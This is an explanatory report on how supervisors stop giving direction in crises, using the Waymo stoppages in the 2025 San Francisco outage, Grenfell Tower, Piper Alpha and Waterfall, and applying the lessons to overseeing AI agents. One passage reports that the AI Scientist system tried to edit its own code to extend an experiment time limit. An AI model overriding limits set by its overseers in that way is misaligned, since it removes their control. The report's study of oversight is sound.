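# When a supervisor stops giving direction in a crisis: how human oversight fails and which designs help

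## What it means for a supervisor to withdraw direction

A supervisor withdraws direction when they stop telling the people or machines under them what to do but keep the formal authority to do so. Management researchers call one version of this laissez-faire leadership, in which a leader holds the post but avoids leading. Accident investigators have found it in industry and transport. Software engineers have had to consider it since companies began using AI agents, which are language models that use tools to pursue a task over many steps, for example by running code or sending messages. The engineers must decide what an agent should do when the human in charge does not reply.

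On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. At 5.14pm the city sent an ambulance towards Natoma Street and 7th Street, but a stationary driverless taxi blocked its way. City staff rang the emergency hotline of Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the taxis, at 5.28pm to ask it to move the car, and again at 5.55pm to ask when someone would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another call to the hotline that evening kept a dispatcher on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with the state regulator.

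The car may also have been waiting for an answer. The filing gives no reason for that stop, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes the general pattern. The cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, and occasionally send a request for a human to confirm their choice. That evening, requests came in faster than staff could answer them. By Waymo's count, 829 of its cars were in the outage area between noon and 11pm, and they stood still for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. In 96% of these, the car eventually drove on without anyone coming to retrieve it.

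### Who directs whom

The car in this story is a subordinate, meaning a person, automated system or AI agent that works under a supervisor's authority. The supervisor is whoever has formal authority to direct and stop that work, in this case Waymo's remote staff and the managers above them. Formal authority is the recognised right to give orders, whether it comes from law, rank or contract, and a person can hold it without giving any. Direction means the orders, goals, priorities and answers that the subordinate needs from the supervisor. Delegation is an explicit transfer of the authority to make a stated kind of decision, such as crossing dark junctions without asking. The dispatcher on hold was neither supervisor nor subordinate. The city could ask Waymo to move a car but could not direct the fleet.

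Writers on AI describe this gap between seeing a problem and being able to act on it as the difference between oversight and control. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) complain that policy documents conflate the two. They take their definition of control from older work on company boards, which describes it as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Oversight is watching and judging what others do. They distinguish the two partly by timing, since control comes before or during the work and much oversight comes after it, and they insist that oversight can prevent harm only if it is backed by some control. San Francisco's dispatchers had oversight in this sense because they knew which car was blocking which ambulance, but the people at the other end of the phone line had control.

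*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents, divides oversight into knowledge of what a system can do, observation of what it is doing, control over it, and timely intervention. Intervention depends on the other three, since a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it.

### Three forms of withdrawal

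A supervisor may keep a decision without either making it or delegating it, so subordinates may get many orders but not the one they most need. One example is the fire at Grenfell Tower in London, which killed 72 people on 14 June 2017. The London Fire Brigade's standing advice for tall blocks was that residents should stay in their flats, on the assumption that a fire stays in the flat where it starts. Once the fire had spread, someone in command had to withdraw that advice. According to the trade magazine Inside Housing, the public inquiry found that this should have happened between 1.30am and 1.50am, but residents kept hearing the old advice until 2.47am.

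A supervisor may also stop giving direction of any kind. Cars stuck in Waymo's queue received no confirmation, refusal, or instruction to pull over, though this lasted only minutes.

In the remaining form, the supervisor stays formally in charge while others act, which is harder to see from outside because the work continues. *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 56*, by Apps and Heath, recounts that at 2.35am on the night of the fire, Joanne Smith, a senior manager in the brigade's control room, decided with a colleague to start telling callers to get out. Fire chiefs did not drop the stay-put policy until twelve minutes later. Automated systems make this form easier to build in. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include a human only to meet a formal requirement, with no provision for that human's own judgement, and Passi and Singh warn that people in such posts end up more likely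 to be blamed for harm than able to prevent it.

These forms blend into one another. If a commander delays one decision for an hour, others may begin to act without waiting.

### Why supervisors go silent

The most obvious cause is incapacity, when the supervisor faints, falls ill or dies. Absence is nearly as obvious, and includes the supervisor who is well and willing but out of reach. Another cause is overload, which Waymo reports. Its representatives told a city hearing in March 2026 that about 70 people are on hand at any given time to help its cars, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employs 70 remote operators and has about 3,000 cars. Either way, there is one person for more than 40 cars, which works as long as few cars need help at once.

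The cause is uncertain. CBS News reported that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base, in which case their supervisor was absent rather than overloaded. Waymo's backlog would explain why nearly all the cars eventually moved on, but so would a restored signal. Some cars may have been held up by the backlog and others by the lost signal.

A supervisor who freezes is present, conscious and informed but still does not decide. Sir Martin Moore-Bick, who chaired the Grenfell inquiry, concluded that the first incident commander did not evacuate the building mainly because nobody had trained him for it and the stay-put policy had become an "article of faith". People tend to put freezing down to character instead.

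Finally, a supervisor may not know there is a crisis. One senior officer told the Grenfell inquiry that pictures on Sky News had helped prompt the decision to abandon the stay-put advice. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Inquiry day 24* reported that the television in the main control room was off.

The right remedy depends on why the supervisor stopped giving direction. Adding staff helps a supervisor who is overloaded, but not one who misunderstands what is happening. Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who works on self-driving car safety, as saying that the San Francisco stoppages were an "operational management failure" and apparently not a fault in the cars' software. If he is right, better driving software alone would not fix the problem.

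### What subordinates do in the silence

A subordinate who receives no direction still does something, even if that is to stand still. There are five of these default actions, each sensible in some everyday setting and bad in another.

| Default action | Where it is right | Where it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | A baker on the night shift cannot reach the manager and bakes the usual order. | The baker carries on after smelling gas. |
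| Stop | A crane driver loses sight of the person giving hand signals and halts the lift. | A motorist loses the satnav and halts in the fast lane. |
| Wait | A shop assistant holds an unusually large refund until the manager is back from lunch. | A lifeguard holds off from a rescue until the head lifeguard answers the radio. |
| Act on own judgement | A teacher on a school walk finds the path flooded and picks another. | A cook swaps an ingredient without knowing about a guest's allergy. |
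| Follow someone else | Office workers follow the fire warden down the stairs. | Drivers in fog follow the tail lights ahead into a ditch. |

Stopping is easily confused with waiting, which leaves an activity half done and the question still open instead of ending it. Waymo's cars waited, some of them in the middle of junctions. Later the company directed them to pull over and park, which was a stop. Even pulling over is not always safe. Manheim and Homewood point out that a car that pulls over and awaits instructions depends on somebody noticing, and a delivery car may have nobody on board.

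One car waiting at a dark junction is a nuisance, but hundreds of waiting cars also get in each other's way. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one might first require moving another. Waymo says its practice of asking for confirmation dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but this is limited evidence that they would have done better without human help. If the cars requested help mainly at the junctions where the software had the lowest confidence, we can infer little from the easy crossings about how they would have handled the hard ones.

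### Silence on purpose, and answers without thought

A supervisor can also be silent deliberately and do nothing wrong. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that AI agents need this kind of supervision, since reviewing every step defeats the purpose of having an agent. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of correspondence an hour for a research leader. Before it starts, she sets rules, limits, values and the conditions under which it must come back to her. Afterwards, she inspects the logs and revises her instructions. They find a precedent in the work of the management writer Peter Drucker, in which a manager sets goals and limits beforehand and assesses the results afterwards. They also use the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of supervising a machine, in which the human plans, teaches, monitors, intervenes and learns.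 As automation grows, they argue, the useful effort shifts from monitoring to planning beforehand and learning afterwards. Armies do something similar under mission command, where a commander states the aim and leaves the method to subordinates.

Delegation differs from withdrawal because the subordinate knows that the supervisor's silence means "carry on, within the limits". But delegation relies on escalation, the passing of a problem to someone with more authority, and that person must be available to respond. Waymo's cars could handle ordinary junctions with dark traffic lights themselves, and they asked a human when in doubt. When answers came late, the delegation failed in just the cases that the company had reserved for humans.

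One remedy is to give more direction in advance. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said the company can now notify its whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars at traffic lights that are out do not need to request direction (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). Another remedy is to keep someone in reserve. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for rules requiring backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

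A supervisor can also delegate more than they intended. Passi and Singh distinguish delegating an action from delegating discretion, the judgement about how to carry it out. Anyone who gives an AI agent a broad goal delegates both. Setting a limit also doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep to it. When experiments ran over their time limit in tests of the AI Scientist, a research system Sakana AI introduced in 2024, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

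A supervisor can also fail by approving requests without reading them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this "approval fatigue". Users face so many prompts from an agent that they stop paying attention to what they allow. The subordinate gets an answer every time, but nobody has considered the request. Because the log shows only approvals, this supervisor can be harder to detect than one who has stopped responding. The volume of messages agents produce helps explain the fatigue. Passi and Singh cite a trial in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not measure how common approval fatigue is.

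### Why a crisis makes the gap costly

When a supervisor doesn't answer on a quiet day, it usually does little harm because earlier orders still fit, but in a crisis following those orders may be dangerous. The advice to stay put was reasonable for a fire in one flat but became deadly once the fire had spread and smoke had filled the staircase.

Direction can also come too late to help. Judged by the inquiry's window, the advice at Grenfell changed roughly an hour late, and by then many of those still inside could no longer escape. The San Francisco dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. A 2024 California law required driverless-car companies to have, by July 2026, a phone line on which emergency crews reach a human within 30 seconds, KQED reports.

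A subordinate who hears nothing cannot tell whether the supervisor agrees, has not seen the message, or is incapacitated. In the Grenfell Tower fire, silence led residents whom operators had told to stay to believe that the instruction still stood. The Independent reported that the fire brigade had a policy of not ringing callers back, so these residents learned of the new advice only if they happened to call again. Operators using their own judgement also gave inconsistent advice. The Gazette reported from the inquiry that an operator told one caller at 1.28am to get everybody out, while another caller was told a minute later to stay because help was coming.

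### Four questions for every case

The following cases come from very different workplaces, but the same four questions apply to each. The San Francisco case shows why these questions are less simple than they sound.

1. Who could decide? Waymo's remote staff could answer one car's request, but only the company could change the instructions for the whole fleet.
2. Who knew that the supervisor was silent? The dispatchers did, after 31 calls to the hotline that took up more than two and a half hours between them. In the end the mayor contacted Waymo directly. He had already had to do so during an emergency in June 2025, according to SFMTA.
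3. What was the default action? Most of the stalled cars, on Waymo's account, waited for confirmation where they stood.
4. Who could stop the work? The recognised right to halt an activity without asking anyone first is called stop authority. Waymo had it over its service and used it, by its own report, at 5.55pm. The city's records show the most complaints between 6pm and 8pm, after the service had officially stopped, because halting new trips did not clear the cars already stuck in the road.

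## Piper Alpha, 1988: a platform manager who gave no orders

On the night of 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen, and killed 167 men. Many of the crew gathered in the accommodation block, as they had learned to do in an emergency, and waited for instructions. None came, and smoke killed 81 men in the block, according to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a digest of the public inquiry's report.

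Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led that inquiry, which sat for 180 days and published its report in November 1990. Some of the evidence he wanted was on the seabed. Macleod and Richardson point out in *Piper Alpha* that little physical evidence remained and that no senior member of the platform's management survived. Nobody could ask the manager why he acted as he did, so what we know of his conduct comes from other people.

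### From the first explosion to the collapse

At about 9.45pm a pump stopped. It moved condensate, a liquid that is mostly propane, into the pipeline that carried oil ashore, and without the pump the platform might have had to shut down. The night shift tried to restart it, then turned to the spare. They knew the spare was due for maintenance, but not that the day shift had removed its safety valve and covered the open pipe with a loosely fitted metal plate. The inquiry concluded that about 30kg of condensate most likely leaked past the plate, and it exploded at about 10pm.

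The platform was built to handle oil, and its walls could hold back a fire but not a blast. Occidental, the operator, later added gas equipment and put some of it next to the control room. *"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990), a summary of the evidence by an engineer whose firm investigated the accident for the Crown, describes how the explosion broke through the wall, wrecked the control room and knocked out the electricity, many of the emergency supplies and the communication systems. The radio room was also unusable. Within about a minute black smoke covered the helicopter deck, and by 10.04pm the men had left the control room.

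Burning oil spilled to the deck below. At 10.20pm the heat burst a gas pipeline from Tartan, a neighbouring platform, and a fireball more than 150 metres across engulfed Piper Alpha. A second gas line burst at about 10.50pm and a third at about 11.20pm. The structure sagged, and the main accommodation block slid into the sea with everyone still inside.

Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, and so did two men from a rescue boat. Macleod and Richardson attribute 109 of the deaths to smoke, 13 to drowning and 11 to injuries including burns. The cause was unclear for four, and searchers never found the other 30 bodies. Most of the dead had therefore survived the first explosion, some for long enough that an order could have saved them.

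### What the manager did and did not do

Each platform has an offshore installation manager, who runs production on ordinary days and takes command of everyone on board in an emergency. The manager has this much authority partly because platforms are remote. *Decision making in offshore emergencies*, a conference paper from Robert Gordon University in Aberdeen, notes that a platform can be more than 100 miles from the coast, so the people on it must be able to cope alone. Cullen wrote that the manager's decisions could determine who survived, and that the job needed "a level of command ability which is not a feature of normal management posts".

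Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*, which quotes from Cullen's report, says that the manager appeared to be in a state of shock and did not take control of the emergency response or the evacuation. Nobody ordered the crew to abandon the platform. According to the Oil & Gas Journal (1990), Cullen's report found that no one made a systematic attempt at any stage to lead the men out of the accommodation.

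The engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, who analysed the accident in 1993, suggested that the manager probably knew the lifeboats were out of reach and that this may have added to his panic. He died, so this is a guess, though a reasonable one. Macleod and Richardson explain that the evacuation plan relied mainly on helicopters and assumed that no accident would disable the helicopter deck almost immediately. When smoke covered the deck, the manager had no rehearsed order left to give.

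He and his crew hadn't practised much either. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety, the platform held 13 evacuation drills in one six-month period, when the rule was one a week, and no full-scale shutdown drill in the three years before the explosion. About a year before the explosion, an engineering report warned the company's management that a large gas fire could make evacuation difficult, but management judged such a fire unlikely. Because nobody had prepared the manager for the event, it's hard to say how much of his freezing was due to him personally, as with the first commander at Grenfell Tower.

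Someone else could have taken over, but Paté-Cornell found that "no one took charge except the personalities that emerged as leaders". The control room was also gone, and Occidental had no written procedure for losing it.

### Those who waited and those who left

The crew's default action was to wait at their muster point, the galley on the fourth floor of the main accommodation module. The galley was just under the helicopter deck, which made sense for men who expected to leave by helicopter, but the module wasn't smoke-proof.

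Everyone who survived got to the sea some other way. The table follows Sylvester-Evans, whose figures are approximate.

| Where the survivors had been | How they got off | Number |
|---|---|---|
| On the lower decks or in the control room | Down knotted ropes at the north-west corner, or by jumping once the 10.20pm fireball reached them | About 30 |
| In the accommodation | Down a hose or by jumping at the south-west corner | 8 |
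| In the accommodation, then on the helicopter deck | By jumping 174 feet | 5 |
| In the accommodation, then in a shelter on the deck outside | By jumping from 107 feet, after the deck had partly collapsed | About 15 |

This accounts for 59 of the 61 survivors, counting a chemist whom a rescue boat picked up within about five minutes. Roughly half of them were never in the accommodation that night, so their survival is little evidence of whether leaving it was wise. The fairer comparison is between the 28 or so who left the accommodation and lived and the 81 who stayed and died.

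Even that comparison makes leaving look safer than it was, because it omits the men who left the accommodation and died anyway. Their exact number is unknown, but if 165 people from the platform died and 81 of them were in the accommodation, at most 84 died after leaving it. The true number must be lower, because some of the 84 died at their posts and some of the 30 missing men may never have left the accommodation. Even if all 84 had left, one in four of those who left (28 of 112) would have survived, compared with none of those who stayed to the end.

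The men who left may have been fitter, nearer a door or better at finding their way around, but at least one of them did not know the platform. Brian Appleton, a technical assessor to the inquiry, recalled a man who had arrived at 4pm that day for his first job offshore. The explosion woke him, and he left the accommodation without knowing where he was. He decided that hitting the deck would be a better death than burning, and jumped, according to Energy Voice's report of Appleton's speech.

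The group at the north-west corner had some direction, but it didn't come from the platform manager. Flight Safety Australia's *Piper Alpha after 35 years* describes the escape of Ed Punchard, the 28-year-old diving coordinator. His superintendent told him to find a way out and left him to decide how. Smoke blocked the stairs up, so he came back down to a corner where about 20 men stood wondering what to do. He climbed a few rungs down a ladder, saw a huge fire under the other side of the platform, and shouted up that they had to get off. They then threw a rope over the side, and he went first.

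### Could anyone have carried out an order to leave?

The planned evacuation was impossible almost from the start. Helicopters could not land, smoke blocked the way to the lifeboats, and the crew failed to launch any lifeboats or rafts. Several survivors told the inquiry that nobody had ever shown them where the life rafts were or how to launch them.

Someone could still have given a cruder order, telling the men to escape by whatever means they could. John Wakeham, the energy secretary, presented Cullen's report to Parliament on 12 November 1990. According to Hansard (1990), the official record of debates, he said that the death toll in the accommodation "might have been significantly reduced" if someone had told the men this. Human Factors 101 goes further, saying that attempting to abandon the platform would certainly have saved lives, and quotes Cullen's verdict that staying "meant certain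 death".

Even without the public address system, someone could have shouted the order in the galley, where many of the men were. Getting them down was harder. The ropes at the north-west corner worked best in the first 20 minutes, while that corner was clear of smoke, and most of the men who used them had started low on the platform. Punchard found the way up blocked by smoke after a couple of flights, and men coming down from the fourth floor might have met the same smoke. Those who left the accommodation after 10.20pm had to go down a hose or jump.

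Men who reached the water weren't necessarily safe either. Iain Letham, a deckhand, told the inquiry that his rescue boat had picked up four men, pulled away, and had turned back for two more when the explosion came. The Herald reported that he was the only one of the nine on board to survive.

If an order had emptied the accommodation and one man in four had lived, as in the pessimistic estimate above, it would have saved about 20 of the 81. Crowding on the few ways down could have lowered that number, and an order in the first ten minutes could have raised it. The calculation is crude, but it supports Cullen's careful "might" and suggests that many men would have died even under a good commander.

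The manager also had to decide without knowing how the night would end. Alastair Letty, master of the support vessel Tharos, made this point in his own defence after survivors criticised him. According to The Herald, he told the inquiry that witnesses saw the disaster unfold "without knowledge of what was to happen next". At 10.05pm, a manager who told 100 people to climb down ropes in the dark could have expected to be blamed if the fire had then gone out. By 10.20pm, uncertainty was a much weaker defence, because a fireball had engulfed the platform and no helicopter was going to land on it.

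Macleod and Richardson say that the lack of communication from Piper Alpha also delayed help from Tharos, which was close by and carried powerful water cannon. Its crew then opened so many cannon that the water pressure dropped too low for the pump to work.

### Tartan and Claymore keep producing

Piper Alpha was the hub of a pipeline network. Oil from Texaco's Tartan platform flowed to Occidental's Claymore platform, then joined Piper Alpha's oil on the way to a terminal on the island of Flotta in Orkney. Gas lines connected Piper Alpha to Tartan, Claymore and MCP-01, a compression platform run by Total. Tartan and Claymore each had its own installation manager.

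Tartan only began to shut down its oil production at about 10.40pm, 40 minutes after the fire on Piper Alpha started, and Claymore at about 11pm, an hour after it started.

Sources differ on what the managers were waiting for. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety, they knew that Piper Alpha had a problem but not how bad it was, and they assumed that someone would tell them to shut down if they needed to. The explosion had cut communications from Piper Alpha, so nobody there could tell them. Human Factors 101 says instead that the crews could see the platform burning but did not feel empowered to stop production without an instruction from shore.

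These explanations call for different remedies. Managers who expect a call from a burning platform need a rule that losing contact is a reason to shut down. If they think the decision belongs to head office, head office needs to tell them beforehand that the decision is theirs. Neither account mentions a rule against a manager shutting down his own platform. A belief about their authority seems to have held the managers back, and stop authority is of little use to managers who doubt they have it.

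Cullen put much of the delay down to lack of preparation. The managers had never considered, or been trained in, what to do if a connected platform was disabled. The procedures that linked the three platforms all depended on communications working. Different companies ran the platforms, which made it easier for each to plan only for its own emergencies. Cullen thought that joint exercises would have avoided much of the misunderstanding and indecision on Tartan and Claymore. When nobody called, the managers continued production by default, as they had rightly done on every other day.

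### Would an earlier shutdown have changed the outcome?

Macleod and Richardson conclude that shutting off the gas lines would almost certainly not have made a difference. Closing a valve on Tartan would have left the gas already in the pipe, which Sylvester-Evans puts at about 450 tonnes. That gas had to be let out to make the pipe safe, and the neighbouring platforms could not have burned off enough of it in time. The Center for Chemical Process Safety says emptying the lines would have taken several days.

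The emergency valve on Piper Alpha's oil export line appears not to have closed tightly. As long as Tartan and Claymore kept pumping, some of their oil could flow back into Piper Alpha, where it ran out of a broken pipe, flooded the floor and overflowed to the level below. There it fed the fire that burst the gas lines. Macleod and Richardson conclude that shutting the oil lines would probably have made a difference.

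The first gas line burst at 10.20pm, and Macleod and Richardson regard the platform as doomed from then on. An earlier oil shutdown could therefore have saved Piper Alpha only if it had starved the fire before that time. Stopping the oil at 10.15pm would probably have been too late, and nobody can say whether 10.05pm would have been early enough. The backflow is also uncertain, since Sylvester-Evans calls it only a possibility and investigators could not inspect the valve. The delay on Tartan and Claymore was a serious failure of command, but the evidence that it caused deaths is weaker than the evidence about the accommodation.

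### Fire pumps that needed a person

Piper Alpha had pumps that could start automatically and spray seawater on a fire. On the night of the accident they were set to manual, and they delivered no water.

The crew switched the pumps to manual when divers were in the sea because a starting pump could drag in anyone close to its intake. This had happened to a diver some years earlier, though he survived. There was so much diving that the pumps stayed on manual most of the time. The intakes already had grilles, and other platforms switched their pumps to manual only when a diver was working close to an intake. In 1983 a fire protection audit recommended that Piper Alpha end its practice, but it continued.

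Automatic mode was meant to start the pumps even if the control room was empty. The override put them in manual mode, so a person had to start each one by hand at the pump itself. Men tried several times to get there, but smoke and flames drove them back.

Water might have cooled the gas pipes and delayed the rupture at 10.20pm, giving the men in the accommodation more time, though it would not have put out the fires. But the pumps might not have helped much even if they had run. Tests in May 1988 had found about half the sprinkler heads blocked in the module where the fires were worst, and the explosion may have broken the water main.

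### Training managers to command

Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the industry accepted them all. The best known is the safety case, a document in which an operator must show the regulator that it has identified and can control its major hazards, and that the crew have a temporary refuge and a way to escape. Responsibility for offshore safety moved from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

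Other reforms concerned the person in charge. In January 1992 a minister told Parliament that the HSE, the industry's training body, and employers' and workers' representatives were working on a training standard for emergency command (Hansard, 1992). *Selecting Managers for a Hazardous Environment* reports interviews with personnel and operations managers at 38 oil and gas companies in the UK about how they chose, trained and assessed installation managers. The interviews paid particular attention to whether a candidate could take command in a serious emergency.

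Larken, a retired rear admiral whose company trained and assessed managers in simulated emergencies, describes the training in *Practical Emergency Management* (1995). In his example, a gas leak explodes at night and the manager reaches the command centre within two minutes. He has to work out what has happened, state his objectives aloud, broadcast to the crew, and start planning for evacuation while others fight the fire. An expert observer follows his reasoning, coaches him during the exercise, and gives feedback on specific actions.

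Larken lists freezing "in clear sight of reality" among the reactions to stress, and it fits the descriptions of Piper Alpha's manager. Larken more often saw less dramatic failures. Under pressure, managers fell back on the familiar details of damage control and headcounts and stopped thinking about what would happen next. A commander who does this stays busy but leaves the main decision unmade. One manager became, in effect, a telephone operator who took orders from his own team.

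Larken borrowed from the Royal Navy's course for submarine commanders, which about a quarter of candidates failed. He didn't think companies should push their managers as hard, but he insisted that a skilled observer could still judge how a person performed under pressure.

The evidence that such assessments work is thin. Larken reported that most of the managers his company had trained and assessed showed the abilities they needed, but he was selling the training and gave no figures for real emergencies. FABIG, a technical group on fires and explosions, summarises a study that tried to test one selection method by comparing managers' personalities with how well they handled a simulated emergency. The study called its results preliminary because the exercise was small, and even a clear result would only have shown who did well in a simulation.

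Real disasters are too rare to settle the matter. Larken estimated that a manager might face a major one once or twice in a career, or never. We could learn more from smaller accidents. Larken counted around 100 reported offshore gas releases a year, about a tenth of them as large as the one that began the Piper Alpha disaster. Comparing how assessed and unassessed managers handled these releases would be a better test than another simulation.

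Larken's exercise also gives the manager a working public address system and a command centre to go to, even though Piper Alpha lost its control room and its communications in the first explosion. Larken wants team members to support a struggling commander and suggests two who might act as deputy, but he doesn't say what would have to happen for the deputy to take over.

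## Waterfall, 2003: a collapsed train driver and a guard who did not brake

Nobody took over when the manager froze on Piper Alpha, but the state railway in New South Wales, Australia, had two safeguards in case a train driver collapsed at the controls. A foot pedal was supposed to put the brakes on if the driver stopped holding it, and a guard in the rear cab had an emergency brake. On 31 January 2003 a driver collapsed, and neither safeguard stopped his passenger train from overturning on a bend near Waterfall, about 40km south of Sydney. The driver and six passengers died.

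Justice Peter McInerney led a Special Commission of Inquiry, which reported on the causes in January 2004 and on the railway's safety management a year later. Most of the technical detail comes from the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall*, an investigation report released alongside the Commission's.

### From the station to the bend

The train left Waterfall just before 7.13am with 47 passengers. It carried two data recorders, but the railway had not finished commissioning them and nobody had switched them on. Investigators had to work out the train's speed from the times it crossed successive sections of track.

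The driver pulled away normally, but shortly after the platform the power went to its highest setting and stayed there. The limit was 75km/h on the straight and 60km/h on the bend, which the train entered at about 117km/h. (Railway Gazette gives the limit as 50km/h, but that applied to the next, sharper bend.) The investigators calculated that the train might have stayed upright on the first bend at up to 110km/h, so slowing by about 7km/h could have been enough to keep it on the track there, though it might still have come off at the next bend.

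The train took about 88 seconds to travel from the station to a signal near the bend. About 68 of those seconds came after the driver's last probable action, the move to full power. Any safeguard had to detect the problem and slow the train within that time.

The driver, Herman Zeides, was 53. McInerney concluded that he had lost consciousness after a cardiac arrest, while the ministry's investigators called incapacity highly probable. One of his coronary arteries was up to 90% blocked, and there was so little blood around his body that his heart may have stopped before the impact. The ministry's investigators couldn't tell whether he had set full power before he collapsed or while collapsing.

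They also considered a microsleep, a brief lapse of attention in a tired person. Zeides was on his second day back from a five-week holiday, and his shift began at 1.12am. The evidence for a medical cause was stronger, but under either explanation nobody was directing the train, and it kept running at the last setting he had given it.

### How a dead-man pedal works

A dead-man device makes a train stop by default rather than continue. The driver has to hold a control in a set position to keep the brakes off. If they let go, the device cuts the power and applies the emergency brakes at once.

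The Tangara, the type of train that crashed, had two such controls. One was a foot pedal that the driver had to hold in a middle position, because pressing too hard or too lightly would trigger the brakes. The other was a handle on the power lever that the driver had to keep twisted. The driver needed to use only one of them, and Zeides was probably using the pedal.

The weight of an unconscious driver's leg could hold the pedal down. Investigators measured the pedal on this train and on five others, and found that a driver needed a force of 84 to 96 newtons to set it, roughly the weight of 9kg. The pedal then stayed down until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons, or about 4 to 5.5kg. An unconscious driver therefore had to supply only about half the force needed to set it.

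The investigators then asked three police volunteers of the driver's height and build to slump in a train simulator. Drivers heavier than 110kg could hold the pedal down with the weight of their legs alone if both feet were well forward. One foot was enough if the legs were crossed, and a foot or knee could also get wedged under the desk or the heater. The investigators repeated some of the tests in a moving train and got the same results. Zeides weighed about 118kg. According to Research Data Australia, the Commission also concluded that the weight of his legs held the pedal in place after he collapsed.

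The device passed its tests after the accident, and it would have stopped the train if the driver had slid off his seat. But it detected only pressure, which its designers had treated as proof that the driver was conscious.

### What the railway already knew

The railway had known about this problem for more than 14 years. In November 1988, the year the Tangara entered service, an instructor wrote to the project manager that when he put his feet well forward on the pedal, the weight of his legs kept it down while the train was under power. Jamming his feet under the heater, he wrote, had the same effect.

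In December 1990 the manufacturer, Goninan, replied that it couldn't reproduce the problem. Three months later it accepted that the weight of a driver's legs could in theory hold the pedal down, but only if he weighed more than 115kg. The railway could then have checked how many of its drivers were that heavy. Zeides weighed 116kg at his medical in May 2001, and the doctor passed him as fit.

An outside expert named Anderson had also found the same danger when he examined a similar train in 1992, according to testimony reported by the World Socialist Web Site (2003), a partisan outlet hostile to the state government. He said he had repeated the warning about Tangaras in 1994 and 1999 and recommended a second device to check that the driver was alert. A steering committee turned him down, saying that the train's movement would shake an unconscious driver's foot off the pedal, a claim that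 could have been tested in an afternoon with a heavy volunteer on an empty train.

Letters, studies and risk assessments accumulated over the 12 years before the crash, but the NSW Ministry of Transport found that nobody had improved the pedal's safety function. The only change to the system was to the direction the handle twisted, because drivers were complaining of injuries such as repetitive strain. Nobody was clearly responsible for fixing the pedal, and the railway had no risk register to keep the problem visible. Lawyers for the manufacturer argued that no foot pedal could be free of limitations and that the railway had not specified one that was.

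Routine checks could not have revealed the fault. Every 90 days an engineer pressed the pedal until a light came on, which showed that pressure engaged it, but nobody checked whether a limp leg would release it.

Some drivers also defeated the pedal deliberately. The investigators found marks under the desk in the train's rear cab that matched the handle of a signal flag, which could be wedged there to hold the pedal down. They found similar marks in all 29 of the other Tangara cars they sampled at random. There was no evidence that Zeides ever wedged the pedal down, but the marks suggest that many drivers found it a nuisance and that the railway was relying on a device some of its staff routinely disabled.

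The railway designed its other precautions on the assumption that the pedal would always work. Its medical standards, for example, did not require doctors to look for drivers at risk of sudden heart trouble, because the pedal was supposed to stop the train if the driver collapsed.

### The guard at the other end

The guard, William Van Kessel, was in the rear cab of the 81-metre train. His training workbook said he "must be prepared to stop a train immediately if an emergency situation arises". On paper, he therefore had the authority to stop the train, and he also had the means. The crew had tested his emergency brake in Sydney before leaving, and investigators found the valve still closed after the crash. He could also have called the driver by intercom or rung a bell.

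Railway Gazette reports that McInerney thought the guard should have realised something was wrong and braked. The guard told the Commission that he did not realise the train was out of control until it failed to slow at the usual place, by which time it was too late.

Recognising it earlier would have been hard. For the 15 minutes before Waterfall, the train had been on a stretch where the limit was as high as 115km/h, so a high speed would not have felt strange. Other drivers also went too fast after Waterfall. A train that kept to the limits there could average at most 69km/h over one 1,280-metre section, but in the week up to the accident 77 of 209 trains averaged more than that, one of them 89km/h, though all of them braked for the bend. Guards had probably got used to speeds of up to 90km/h on the straight, and this guard knew Zeides as a careful driver.

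By a rough calculation, the guard had little time to act. If the train gained speed evenly from 40km/h, the limit just after the station, it passed 90km/h about 25 seconds before the signal near the bend. Trains usually accelerate faster at low speeds, so he may have had somewhat longer. In that time he had to notice the speed, decide it was wrong, probably try to reach the driver, wait for an answer, and brake early enough for the train to slow.

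The railway did not train guards to recognise a speeding train or respond to one, and it had no rule about monitoring the driver's health. Drivers and guards could work a whole journey without speaking to each other or even knowing who was in the other cab.

The investigators also describe an authority gradient, a difference in standing that makes a junior colleague reluctant to question a senior one. Some junior guards were unwilling to challenge drivers on anything, and some drivers and guards disliked each other. Drivers expected a guard to contact them before using the emergency brake. That was reasonable in normal conditions, since emergency braking can hurt passengers, but at Waterfall it would have used up several of the seconds the guard had to act.

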